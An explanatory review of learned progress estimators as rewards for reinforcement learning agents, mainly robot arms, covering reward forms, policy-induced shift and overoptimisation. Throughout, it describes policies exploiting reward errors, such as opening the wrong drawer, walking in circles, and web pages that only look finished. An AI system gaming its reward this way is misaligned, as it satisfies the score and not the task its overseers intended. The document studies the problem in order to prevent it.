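# Frozen and continually refit progress estimators as rewards for reinforcement learning agents

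## What does a progress estimator measure, and why does training a policy change its inputs?

A progress estimator is a learned model that scores how far an agent has got through a task, usually from 0 (nothing done) to 1 (finished). Researchers use these scores mainly to train robots by reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number, called a reward, for each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total.

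When a robot arm is trained to open a drawer, the policy is the rule, nowadays a neural network, that picks the arm's next movement. An observation is the information the policy receives at one moment, here a camera image of the arm and the drawer. A rollout is one whole attempt, from the starting pose until the drawer is open or time runs out. The reward is the number that follows each movement, and training changes the policy to increase the total. A replay buffer stores movements and images from past rollouts, and the training algorithm draws batches from it for its updates.

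For a robot arm learning to open a drawer, the simplest reward is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. An arm that starts out moving almost at random will rarely open the drawer, so it will rarely receive a reward to learn from. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds that a signal at the end of the task cannot distinguish a movement that helps from one that does nothing or undoes earlier work. A progress score instead gives feedback at every step.

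Progress estimators differ in their inputs and outputs. Some score only the current image, while others score a short sequence of recent images. The goal can be given as a sentence ("open the drawer") or as a picture of the finished state. Most estimators return a score for the current state, but some return the change between two states. A single image is quick to score but can be ambiguous. For example, a gripper on the handle of a half-open drawer looks much the same whether the arm is opening or closing the drawer.

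### From an expert video to a progress label

No instrument on the robot measures progress, so the training labels have to come from somewhere else, and the usual source is the clock. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, take a video of an expert doing the task, pick a start frame i and a goal frame g, and label any frame j between them with

|j − i| / |g − i|.

If the start is frame 0 and the goal is frame 120, frame 30 gets 30/120 = 0.25, frame 60 gets 0.5 and the goal frame gets 1. The network receives three images (start, current, goal) and learns to predict this fraction. The label depends on all three images, so frame 30 gets 0.5 if the start is frame 20 and the goal is frame 40. Because the formula uses no information about the task, one model can learn from videos of many tasks at once. Ayalew and colleagues also have the network predict a bell curve instead of a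 single number, and the width of the curve measures the uncertainty of the prediction.

Progress labels can also be nonlinear in time. *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity* (Lee, Szot and colleagues, 2021) uses 0.95 raised to the number of steps remaining. In the drawer video, frame 30 then scores about 0.01 and frame 110 about 0.60, where the linear formula gives 0.25 and 0.92, so most of the increase comes near the end. The paper reports that this version did better than a linear one on most of its tasks. In *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), annotators mark the frames where one sub-task ends and the next begins. Each sub-task gets the same number of sample points, and point i out of M gets the label i/M, so a brief grip on the handle can add as much progress as the long reach towards it.

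All of these labels record a position within a successful sequence rather than how far the drawer has moved. In a video where the expert hesitates in front of the handle, the linear label rises even though the expert makes no progress. Zhang and colleagues list this assumption of steady progress among the main weaknesses of current estimators.

It no longer holds once the robot fails. If the handle slips out of the gripper at frame 80 and the drawer slides shut, the formula still returns 0.67. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about stalls and regressions in general, and concludes that elapsed time cannot supply valid labels for failed attempts. Time-based labels are therefore trained only on successful behaviour. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that every demonstration reaches the goal. For the simulated drawer task in Meta-World, a benchmark of table-top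 robot tasks, Ayalew and colleagues trained on 100 successful rollouts from the benchmark's expert policy.

In 100 clean openings, the arm's pose and the drawer's state change together, so an estimator could predict most of the labels from the arm's pose and ignore the drawer. Some researchers reverse or repeat stretches of video to imitate setbacks, but Nie and colleagues object that editing cannot produce a failure state that the original video never contained. They instead have annotators mark events in real robot attempts, such as a dropped object, and train the estimator to score the state after the drop lower than the state before it. These labels give the direction of the change, and annotators don't have to estimate how much progress was lost.

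### Turning a score into a reward

Write f(oₜ) for the estimator's score on the observation at step t. A level reward pays the score itself:

rₜ = f(oₜ).

A difference reward pays the change:

rₜ = f(oₜ₊₁) − f(oₜ).

If four successive images score 0.25, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.30, the level rewards are those four scores, and the difference rewards are 0.15, 0 and −0.10. The two kinds of reward can favour different behaviour. An arm that holds the drawer half open for 100 steps at a score of 0.5 receives a total level reward of 50, more than it could get by opening the drawer in ten steps and ending the attempt, but its difference reward is zero throughout the wait.

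That advantage is smaller than it looks, because most algorithms discount: they multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more. Tan and colleagues work out what this does to the plain difference reward. Over a long rollout the discounted total comes to

Σ γᵗ [f(oₜ₊₁) − f(oₜ)] = −f(o₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ f(oₜ₊₁).

The starting score f(o₀) does not depend on what the policy does next, so the remaining term is a discounted sum of levels, which again rewards staying in a high-scoring state. Discounting inside the difference as well, with a reward of γf(oₜ₊₁) − f(oₜ), removes this incentive. The discounted sum of these rewards is −f(o₀) whatever the policy does, so they cannot change which policy is best or define the task. They serve to speed up learning and must accompany a separate reward for completing the task. Nie and colleagues use the same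 form. In a test on three real-robot tasks, Tan and colleagues found that average success fell from 85.0% to 41.3% without this form of reward, as the robot stopped in states that were good enough.

The guarantee applies to the form of the reward and does not protect against wrong scores. A state that scores too high still draws the policy towards it early in training, when the policy is far from the best one. In Tan and colleagues' system, the completion reward also comes from the estimator, which counts the task as done at an estimated progress of 0.95 or more, so an error near the top of the scale can make that reward wrong.

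In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the difference reward trained better policies than the level reward on all but two tasks, a four-legged "ant" walking and a robot hand turning a block. In those two, rewarding the agent for continuing helped it last long enough to reach the goal. Ayalew and colleagues use a level reward minus a penalty for uncertainty.

### The loop between policy and estimator

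When reinforcement learning begins, an estimator trained on expert videos has to score images of an arm controlled by an untrained policy. Ayalew and colleagues describe an early policy's movements as nearly random and the resulting images as unlike anything in the expert data. For example, the gripper might be above the table, with the elbow at an odd angle and the drawer still shut after a hundred steps. The estimator extrapolates to score these images, and some of its scores are too low and others too high.

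Suppose the estimator gives a score of 0.6 when the gripper closes just in front of a drawer handle without grasping it, because in the expert videos a closed gripper in that position always appeared in the later part of the task. The learning algorithm makes the movements from high-scoring rollouts more likely, so the next batch contains more of these missed grasps. In some of them the arm also pulls back, as it would when opening the drawer, and the score rises to 0.8. The next update makes that movement more likely too. As the policy changes, it produces new observations, the estimator extrapolates to them, and the policy learns from the resulting scores, including their errors. The change in the estimator's inputs caused by the policy's changing behaviour is called policy-induced distribution shift.

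On a fixed set of test images, a progress estimator's overestimates and underestimates may roughly cancel. Training moves a policy towards the overestimates and away from the underestimates, so the average error on held-out expert videos is a poor guide to the error in the states the policy reaches. Tan and colleagues expect exploration to reach regions where the estimator gives spuriously high scores, and Lee and colleagues warn of the same problem when the demonstrations cover only a small part of the possible states. *ProgAgent* (2026) attributes the problem partly to states that look familiar but that the estimator has never scored.

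Two papers show directly that estimators make such errors on a policy's own attempts. *SARM2* (2026) plots scores from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots, on rollouts of folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard. Even after fine-tuning on labelled rollouts, Robometer's progress score often kept rising while the robot visibly struggled, and it sometimes stayed flat while the robot made progress. *RARM* (2026) finds that other reward models give failed attempts at folding cloth a comparatively high total reward. Both papers present a rival estimator and illustrate the errors with only a few rollouts, so they don't establish how common the errors are.

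The best example of a policy moving towards an estimator's errors during training comes from *CriticHack*. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a frozen Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the reward. Before training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the simulator's own record of task completion supplied the reward instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. The arm, task and training method were the same in both runs, so the learned reward made the difference. The result was much the same when the reward was Robometer's progress score minus a small penalty per step. Success then rose by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer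 failures by 11.1.

The arm in this experiment already opened the wrong drawer about one time in seven before the learned reward was introduced, and training made that failure more frequent. Policy-induced shift includes both increases in existing failures and the appearance of new ones. An estimator can therefore fail under this shift even if every image it receives resembles those the first policy produced.

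### Shift that comes from outside

The estimator's inputs also change if someone knocks the camera, repaints the cabinet or puts a lamp on the table. Its scores may suffer, but the reward did not cause the change, and training does not push the change towards whatever scores highest. An engineer can take pictures under the new conditions, measure the estimator's error on them before training starts, and correct it once. With policy-induced shift, the relevant pictures do not exist until the policy has produced them, and any correction to the estimator changes which states the policy visits next.

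Zhang and colleagues distinguish tests that change the camera, background or clutter from tests of imperfect execution (failures, retries, steps in an unusual order), which they call the most demanding test of robustness. Good results on the first kind of test don't establish robustness to the second. Tan and colleagues, for example, changed the objects, layout and background after training, and their robot's success at inserting a square part fell from 19 out of 20 to 15 or 16. That is a respectable result for the policy, but the estimator's scores no longer influenced the policy by then, so the test doesn't show how well the estimator works when training changes its inputs.

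### Freezing, refitting, penalising

Researchers can respond to the loop in three ways. They can freeze the estimator's parameters while the policy trains and rely on broad training data to keep its extrapolation errors tolerable. They can refit the estimator, continuing to train it alongside the policy on data that include the policy's recent rollouts. Or they can penalise uncertainty by reducing the reward wherever the estimator's score looks unreliable.

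Nie and colleagues adapt their estimator to the task using demonstrations and attempts that include setbacks, then freeze it before training the policy. Methods that refit the estimator usually alternate between updating it and training the policy. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes this procedure for estimators of closeness to the goal, with the policy trained on the gain in closeness. Ayalew and colleagues add the policy's rollouts to the replay buffer. At regular intervals, they train the estimator on a batch of expert frames and then on a batch from the buffer, setting the targets for the policy's frames below the estimator's current scores. They call this push-back, and *ProgAgent* has since adopted it.

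These responses are easy to combine. Lee and colleagues refit their estimator, train five copies of it, and lower the reward by an amount that grows with the spread of the five scores. Ayalew and colleagues combine push-back with a deduction based on the width of the predicted bell curve. Tan and colleagues offer an optional check in which the estimator measures progress once from the start image and once from the goal image, and the running score barely changes when the two measurements disagree.

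A penalty reduces the reward the policy gets from the estimator's mistakes without correcting them, while refitting changes the scores themselves. Refitting requires labels for the policy's own frames, but elapsed time can't provide them and nobody has labelled the frames by hand. The common shortcut is to label those frames low because the policy produced them. This makes the estimator similar to the discriminators used in adversarial imitation learning, which are classifiers that learn to tell an agent's behaviour from an expert's while the agent learns to fool them.

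## How does a policy exploit an estimator that stays fixed?

A frozen estimator makes the same errors at the end of training as at the start. Some rollouts score well because the arm made progress and others because the estimator overrated them, and the score alone doesn't separate the two. Training reinforces both kinds, which is enough for a policy to learn to exploit the estimator without any special ability.

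### Selection picks out errors

Suppose an arm learning to open a drawer can reach many different dead ends, such as a gripper jammed against the cabinet or closed on nothing. Each dead end has a true progress of 0.3, and the estimator scores it at 0.3 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A dead end picked at random scores 0.3 on average, but the best-scoring of 10 averages about 0.45, the best of 100 about 0.55 and the best of 1,000 about 0.62. With enough search, a dead end outscores an accurately scored state with a true progress of 0.6. This happens without the estimator becoming less accurate, because a longer search samples more of its errors.

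Any one dead end has about a 1 in 740 chance of scoring above 0.6. A policy that tries 10 of them has about a 1% chance of finding one that does, and a policy that tries 1,000 has about a 74% chance.

Selection also raises the estimates for states with real progress, if the policy reaches enough of them. The highest estimate among 10 states with a true progress of 0.6 and the same random errors would average about 0.75, and it would take roughly 200,000 dead ends to match that. Early in training, however, an arm fails in many ways and seldom gets near the handle, so most of the overestimates are for dead ends.

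Real errors are rarely independent, because a neural network gives similar images similar scores. Suppose the dead ends share three quarters of the variance of their errors. The independent part then has a standard deviation of only 0.05, and the best of 1,000 averages 0.46 instead of 0.62, so searching raises the score less. But the shared part can raise every dead end at once. About one time in 44, it lies at least two standard deviations above zero, which adds 0.17 or more to every score. With 0.17 added, an ordinary dead end scores 0.47 and the best of 1,000 about 0.64. The policy also learns to exploit a shared error more easily, because many similar overrated failures push it in the same direction at every update, whereas a single overrated frame may never recur. Averaging several estimators doesn't help if they all overrate the same failures.

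In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.61 before training, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all rollouts. When the instruction named the upper drawer instead of the middle one, Robometer still scored openings of the middle drawer higher. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. Finding this error took hardly any search because the initial policy already opened the wrong drawer.

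### What the two reward forms invite

As in the half-open drawer example, a level reward can give an arm a higher return for waiting than for finishing. Suppose an attempt lasts at most 100 steps and ends as soon as the drawer is open. An arm that holds a state with a score of 0.8 for 100 steps collects 80. An arm that opens the drawer in 20 steps, with the score rising evenly from 0.05 to 1, collects 10.5. Opening the drawer would be the better behaviour only with a finishing bonus of more than 69.5. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the totals are about 51 and 9. The score of 0.8 may be correct, with the drawer four fifths open, so the incentive to wait doesn't depend on an error in the estimator. In adversarial imitation learning, a related incentive to prolong the attempt is called survival bias.

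*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes an agent trained on DoorKey, a grid puzzle with a key and a locked door, using a reward function that a language model had written as code. The function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high total reward but solving the puzzle in only about 5% of attempts. No learned estimator was involved, but any positive reward that the agent can collect repeatedly has the same effect.

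The incentive reverses if the attempt continues after the drawer is open. The successful arm then collects 10.5 on the way and 1 per step for the remaining 80 steps, a total of 90.5, so waiting at 0.8 no longer gives a higher total. A state that scores higher than the finished task would still be a risk. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from scratch on the progress scores of a video-language model. It tried the discounted form of the difference reward and found that a plain level reward was sufficient. The policies received no success signal during training, so there may have been no early ending to avoid.

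If the estimator decides when an attempt ends, its errors affect training again. Robometer's published training recipe ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. On rollouts of the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that this test stopped 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

With an undiscounted difference reward, all the intermediate scores cancel:

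Σ [f(oₜ₊₁) − f(oₜ)] = f(o_T) − f(o₀),

where o_T is the last observation. Waiting and walking in circles earn nothing. The exploit that remains is a single end state with a false high score. If the starting score is 0, the overrated dead end from the earlier example pays 0.62 once, whereas under a level reward it could pay 62 over 100 steps. A finished drawer with an accurate score pays 1, so the dead end attracts the policy only until it discovers how to finish, unless the estimator rates some dead end above the finished task.

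Gains and losses cancel only if the reward is negative when the score falls. If a designer replaces negative changes with zero, an arm that moves back and forth between scores of 0.4 and 0.6 receives a reward of 0.2 on every cycle. An agent that decides when to stop can also exploit the estimator by ending the attempt when the score happens to peak.

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the reward for agents that operate websites is 1 for completing the task plus half of any change in progress, minus 0.01 per step and 0.2 for each invalid change to the site's records. An agent that reaches a progress of 0.8 and then idles until the 40-step limit receives 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, while one that finishes in 15 steps receives 1 + 0.50 − 0.15 = 1.35. The step penalty discourages idling but does not address a false score at the end.

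### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers first studied the resulting curves closely in language models, and the usual reference is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In the classical pattern, the learned reward keeps rising with further training while a "gold" measure of quality, which is not used in training, eventually declines. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) still describes learned rewards for language models as overoptimised during training and sensitive to irrelevant features such as length.

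The usual precaution is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that a policy may otherwise drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the old. The best policy under this penalty has an exact form:

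π_β(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β).

Here τ is a rollout, r(τ) is its score, and π₀(τ) is its probability under the starting policy. Training multiplies each π₀(τ) by e^(r(τ)/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

Luo and colleagues use this formula to work out which failures will become more frequent. Under weak optimisation, a type of rollout becomes more frequent exactly when its average score exceeds the average of all rollouts. Under strong optimisation, the outcome depends on which type includes the highest-scoring individual rollouts.

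Some invented numbers, close to those of the drawer task, show both effects. Suppose 17% of the first policy's rollouts open the right drawer and score 0.64, while 69% achieve little and score 0.18. The remaining 14% open the wrong drawer. Nine tenths of these score 0.58, and one tenth score 0.90. The formula then gives:

| Strength of optimisation (1/β) | Average score | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
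|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 29% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 44% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 39% | 59% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 6% | 94% |

The average score rises with each row. True success rises, peaks and then collapses, which is the classical overoptimisation curve. Wrong-drawer failures increase from the start, while success is still rising. Stopping at the third row would more than double the success rate but also nearly triple the rate of wrong-drawer failures.

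A policy can exploit a fixed estimator without the decline in true performance that was previously taken as the warning sign. In their main drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues measured about 27% success and 25% wrong-drawer failures after training, and the problem was never visible in the success rate. In a variant of the training that started from a different policy, 302 rollouts that had been ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures, so the policy was learning both behaviors at once.

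The decline also appeared in a restricted set-up, where the learner could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, from which a frozen policy generated the arm's movements. With one of the two training algorithms, the learner settled on the highest-scoring sequences for the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and success fell in both runs. Across 26 settings of this restricted kind, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. Each prediction used an optimisation strength chosen to match the reward gain that the run had reached, so the formula predicted which outcomes would change but not how far training would go. The formula is less exact when training adjusts the whole policy, because training then produces behaviour that the first policy never did.

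A stronger KL penalty only slows the policy's exploitation of the estimator. With Robometer as the reward, wrong-drawer failures increased with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint the researchers measured.

### Cases in robots

The wrong-drawer result recurred when Luo and colleagues repeated the training with another general-purpose reward model, RoboReward-8B. Success rose by 5.9 percentage points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6.

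Their second task, stacking, tests the explanation more strictly because they made the predictions before training. The arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so every stack of the decoy took the place of a correct stack. In one of three arrangements, Robometer gave stacks of the decoy an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. Training on Robometer's scores there raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. In the other two arrangements, one of which only swapped the two cubes, the formula predicted no such increase. Robometer training eliminated the wrong stacks and raised success to 88% and 84%. The same frozen estimator can train a good policy or a bad one, depending on which of the policy's behaviours compete with each other.

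Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies on a physical arm, with 120 attempts for each kind of policy. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on true completion in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. The size of the difference in wrong-drawer failures is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 4 to 25 percentage points. Because all the training took place in simulation, the trial shows that an exploit learned there carries over to a real robot, but not how often one would arise in training on the robot itself.

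Schroeder and colleagues cover more tasks and start from random policies, which have no previously learned behavior to amplify. On 40 tasks, they compared perceived success, the highest progress the estimator predicted, with true success. When a general-purpose model such as GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the reward, most failures had high perceived success but low true success. Policies reached 50% success on 7 tasks when trained on GPT-5's scores, 5 when trained on Gemini's, and 24 when trained on SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1's failures more often came from scores that stayed low and were too flat or noisy to learn from.

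The estimators repeatedly missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave moderate progress scores to scenes that merely resembled the goal, such as when the gripper was close to the object or lined up with it. A version of SOLE-R1 trained only on expert videos and reversed stretches of them gave inflated scores to states that looked nearly finished, and policies exploited it substantially more often. This is direct evidence that the lack of real failures in the training data, described earlier, gives policies something to exploit.

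Perceived success overstates the problem somewhat, because taking the highest score selects overestimates even without any training. With the errors from the worked example, the highest score among 100 frames with a true progress of 0.3 would average 0.55. The contrast between estimators is therefore better evidence than the size of any single gap, though it comes from researchers comparing their own model with its rivals.

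### Why an accuracy check can miss the problem

The usual test overstates how reliably Robometer separates successes from wrong-drawer failures. It measures the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, which was 0.85 on the first drawer policy's rollouts. When Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-drawer failures alone, the probability was 0.54, barely above chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures were of the ordinary, low-scoring kind.

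Training a policy on a frozen estimator does not always lower the estimator's average accuracy. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a frozen estimator judged the direction of progress correctly in 85.2% of cases on rollouts from before reinforcement learning and in 85.5% on rollouts from after it. The paper attributes the small differences between the two sets of rollouts to the improved policy, which reached successful and high-progress states more often. But one type of failure can become more common without lowering the average. In the drawer variant with a different starting policy, Robometer's overall figure was still 0.81 across rollouts from before and after training, even though it ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes more than half the time.

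### Agents that operate screens

A web page can make a task look finished when it isn't. One online shop in the study by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had an "Add to cart" button that changed the page but put nothing in the cart. An estimator that scores only the visible page cannot detect this. The shop was one of 500 websites that language models generated for training agents, and the researchers repaired such defects before training. They also computed progress from the site's records, for example by checking whether the right product was in the cart.

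To test whether progress scores matched real success, they collected attempts by partly trained agents and scored them in three ways: with the checks on the site's records, with a language model that judged the visible pages, and with a simple rule that rewarded visible activity such as clicks and form edits. For each method, they measured the high-progress failure rate, the share of attempts that failed among those with a final progress score above 0.8:

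P(failure | progress > 0.8).

The rate was much lower for the checks on the site's records than for the other two methods. Those checks were also close to calibrated, so a score of 0.7 meant roughly a 70% chance of success. If scores are calibrated, fewer than about 20% of attempts scoring above 0.8 should fail. The rule based on visible activity gave high scores to many attempts that had not met the task's conditions. The language model did better, but it overrated pages that looked plausible when the records behind them were wrong.

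The language model is the closest of the three to a frozen progress estimator, since the checks on the records are ordinary program code. The test measures the model's errors only on existing attempts, not as an agent trains on its scores. The rule that held for the drawer implies that such training would make misleading pages more common wherever they score above the average of the agent's other attempts.

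## When does a frozen estimator still train a good policy?

A policy can improve when it trains on a frozen estimator, even one with exploitable errors. In two of the three stacking arrangements that Luo and colleagues tested, training on Robometer's scores eliminated the wrong stacks. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) and *Large Reward Models* report higher success rates after online training on a reward model whose parameters stayed fixed. The training took place on real robots in the first two and in a simulator in the third.

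| Experiment | Success before | Success after | Training | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: toy monkey onto a towel, real arm | 5% | 50% | 6,000 steps | no |
| Lee and colleagues: pulling out a drawer, real arm | 10% | 80% | 6,000 steps | no |
| *Large Reward Models*: progress score, simulated arm | 56.9% | 60.0% | 30 iterations | no |
| Zhang and colleagues: eight simulated tasks | near 0% | 79% | 100,000 steps | yes |
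| Zhang and colleagues: five tasks, real two-armed robot | 12% | 68% | about 50,000 steps | yes |

Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward, a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together), to grade a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (task complete). The arm received one grade at the end of each attempt, so it could not collect more reward by waiting in a half-finished state. Its starting policy turned random noise into movements, and reinforcement learning changed only the choice of noise. The 6,000 steps equal about 86 maximum-length attempts. When a person supplied the reward instead, the same procedure reached success rates of 75% and 90%. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so chance could explain the difference between 10 and 15 successes on the monkey task, but it could hardly explain the rise from 2 to 16 on the drawer task.

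Freezing alone does not explain these gains. Lee and colleagues repeated the training with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for reasoning about robot scenes, also frozen. Success reached only 10% on the monkey task and 45% on the drawer task. Gemini gave the top grade to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer.

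The gain in *Large Reward Models* is much less certain. The paper uses three frozen models as separate rewards to train a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. One model estimates progress, one compares two frames, and one judges completion. These rewards raised the success rate over 320 parallel environments by 3.1 to 4.1 percentage points, while the simulator's own reward raised it by 10 points. The standard error of a difference between two such rates is about 4 points, so the learned rewards' gains could be noise. The current version of the paper gives a rise from 55.62% to 58.94% over about 768,000 steps. In that version, training on RoboReward-8B lowered the policy's success rate, whereas in the earlier version it raised the rate by 2.2 points.

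The same paper reports a test in which a real robot arm had to place a toy giraffe in a bowl. The researchers recorded 60 attempts, kept those that the frozen completion model accepted, and trained the policy further on them. Successes rose from 23 to 31 out of 60. Because the model only filtered a fixed set of attempts, the policy had little opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

For the simulated tasks in *ReWiND*, the near-zero starting figure is for a comparison policy pretrained on a success bonus alone. The 79% is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

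### Failures in the training data

One possible explanation is that these estimators had already learned to recognize failure. Lee and colleagues created most of their failure examples by changing the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction says to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short and added 7,337 real attempts, good and bad, that people had scored for progress. Zhang and colleagues played part of a successful video backwards, so that a robot that had grasped a cup appeared to drop it, and trained the estimator to lower its score over the reversed part.

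These additions improve accuracy on existing videos. Removing the altered instructions and shortened videos from training raised the average error of a smaller RoboReward model from 0.85 to 1.45 grades, but its error on the real attempts scored by people was about 0.8 either way. Removing the reversed videos lowered ReWiND's rank correlation with the correct order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts from 0.82 to 0.56. Neither ablation included training a policy on the weakened estimator, so the effect on reinforcement learning is an inference.

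A separate simulation by Lee and colleagues gives some support for that inference. They trained policies on reward models of varying accuracy, using three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the policy's eventual success was 0.83. Average accuracy can therefore matter a great deal, despite the blind spot in the wrong-drawer experiment.

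Schroeder and colleagues compared versions of SOLE-R1 to test directly how the failures in the estimator's data affect exploitation. They found more exploitation when real failures were missing from the data.

Researchers disagree about the risk from artificial failures. Zhang and colleagues accept that reversing a video can produce physically impossible sequences, but argue that these do no harm because a robot will never produce them. The survey by Zhang and colleagues warns that implausible failures can introduce artefacts that a policy can exploit. An estimator might learn to recognise backward motion instead of the loss of the object. It would then keep giving a high score when a cup slips sideways out of the gripper, even though the robot never produces an impossible sequence during policy training.

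*Robometer* shows that a large supply of failures may not be enough. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the Robometer model on more than a million attempts, many of them failures, from 21 kinds of robot. When a failed attempt had no progress label, they trained the model to rank it below a successful attempt at the same task, so they didn't have to specify how much progress the failure made. They also paired videos with the wrong instructions and set the progress target for those pairs to zero.

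In Luo and colleagues' experiment, Robometer overrated attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, which is correct behaviour for a different instruction. This is probably because the mismatched pairs in its training data came from different tasks, and most different tasks are easier to tell apart than two drawers of one cabinet. Training data protect a policy only if they include the distinction that separates its own failures from success.

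Liang and colleagues report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best rival in each of their policy-learning comparisons, which include online reinforcement learning. But in the earlier version of *Large Reward Models*, a policy trained on Robometer finished with a success rate of 56.6%, slightly below where it started. Policies trained on that paper's own models, which had learned progress from elapsed time alone, did a little better, though the differences are again within the noise. These results are not evidence that failures in the training data were the deciding factor in that comparison.

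### Where the policy starts

The starting policies in the *RoboReward* experiments succeeded in only about 5% of attempts to place the monkey and about 10% of attempts to open the drawer. But they had learned from many demonstrations on the same kind of arm, so their failures probably included near misses that a progress score could rank. If they had only moved the arm aimlessly, their attempts would have shown much less difference in progress for the estimator to score.

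Zhang and colleagues chose their eight simulated tasks because the starting policy already behaved reasonably on them. On the real robot, they found that the policy's initial performance strongly predicted how well it would learn, and that ReWiND did not help a policy that confidently carried out the wrong task. They attribute this partly to a training objective that kept the policy close to its starting behaviour and partly to the time needed to unlearn a habit. However, they did not compare different starting policies on the same task, and the tasks on which the policy started well may have been easier to learn.

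Starting with a competent policy helps but isn't necessary. Schroeder and colleagues trained policies from random behaviour using scores from a frozen SOLE-R1, and the policies reached 50% success on most of their tasks. A half-competent policy can also start out failing in plausible ways that training then reinforces, as the wrong-drawer policy did.

The behaviours available in the scene may matter more than the initial success rate. Lee and colleagues' drawer task used a small wooden box with one handle, so the arm had no other drawer to open. In Luo and colleagues' cabinet task, training with rewards from the same RoboReward-8B model increased wrong-drawer failures more than successes. The experiments differ in many other ways, including the robot and the training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of drawers. The comparison is still consistent with the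 results for the different stacking arrangements.

The success rates in the table would not reveal this kind of exploit because they do not separate types of failure. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that a better policy does not by itself show that the reward measured progress faithfully.

### How long it trains

Short training gives a policy fewer chances to find the estimator's errors. The real-robot runs were short, with ReWiND's lasting about an hour. None of these projects continued a real-robot run well past its best point to see whether success would fall, so it is plausible but untested that stopping early helps on real robots.

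Keeping a training run short does not make a poor estimator safe. Policies trained for 6,000 steps with rewards from Gemini improved far less than policies trained for the same number of steps with rewards from RoboReward. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, stopping sooner would have reduced the rise in wrong-drawer failures but not prevented it.

Long training with a frozen estimator can also succeed. In the Robomimic simulations, Lee and colleagues trained policies until they stopped improving, and a learned progress score worked almost as well as the simulator's true success signal. A learned yes-or-no judgement of success did significantly worse. These estimators had an unusual advantage because they were trained on attempts at the same simulated tasks, labelled with the simulator's own reward.

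Changes in the policy's behaviour can make its attempts easier to score. *Large Reward Models* reports that the chance that its frozen progress model scored a random success above a random failure rose from 0.874 before reinforcement learning to 0.950 after it. Because the model was frozen, the gain came from the new mix of attempts. Policy-induced shift therefore does not always lead towards the estimator's errors, at least over 30 iterations, though the analysis used only 80 attempts.

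### Adding a true success signal

In *ReWiND*, the policy received the progress score at every step and a bonus for true success. On the real robot, a person confirmed each success, which ended the attempt. The bonus rewards finishing the task independently of the estimator. Zhang and colleagues considered treating a high enough progress score as success, but found that the range of scores varied too much between unfamiliar tasks for a single threshold to work.

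In ReWiND, a policy trained with the bonus but no progress scores stayed near zero on the simulated tasks, so the improvement required the progress scores. The quality of the scores also mattered. With the same bonus and scores from a rival estimator, Video-Language Critic, policies reached about 40% in simulation and improved only from 8% to 10% on the real robot. ReWiND did not test its own scores without the bonus, so the bonus's contribution is unknown.

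RoboReward and SOLE-R1 trained successful policies without any true success signal. Adding one helps protect against an estimator that rates a failure above the finished task, but how much it helps depends on how the designer combines it with the estimator's reward.

### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a designer can add a certain kind of reward without changing which policy is best. Let Φ(s) be any fixed score for a state s, called a potential. If a movement takes the robot from s to s′ and earns the true reward r, the new reward is

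r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

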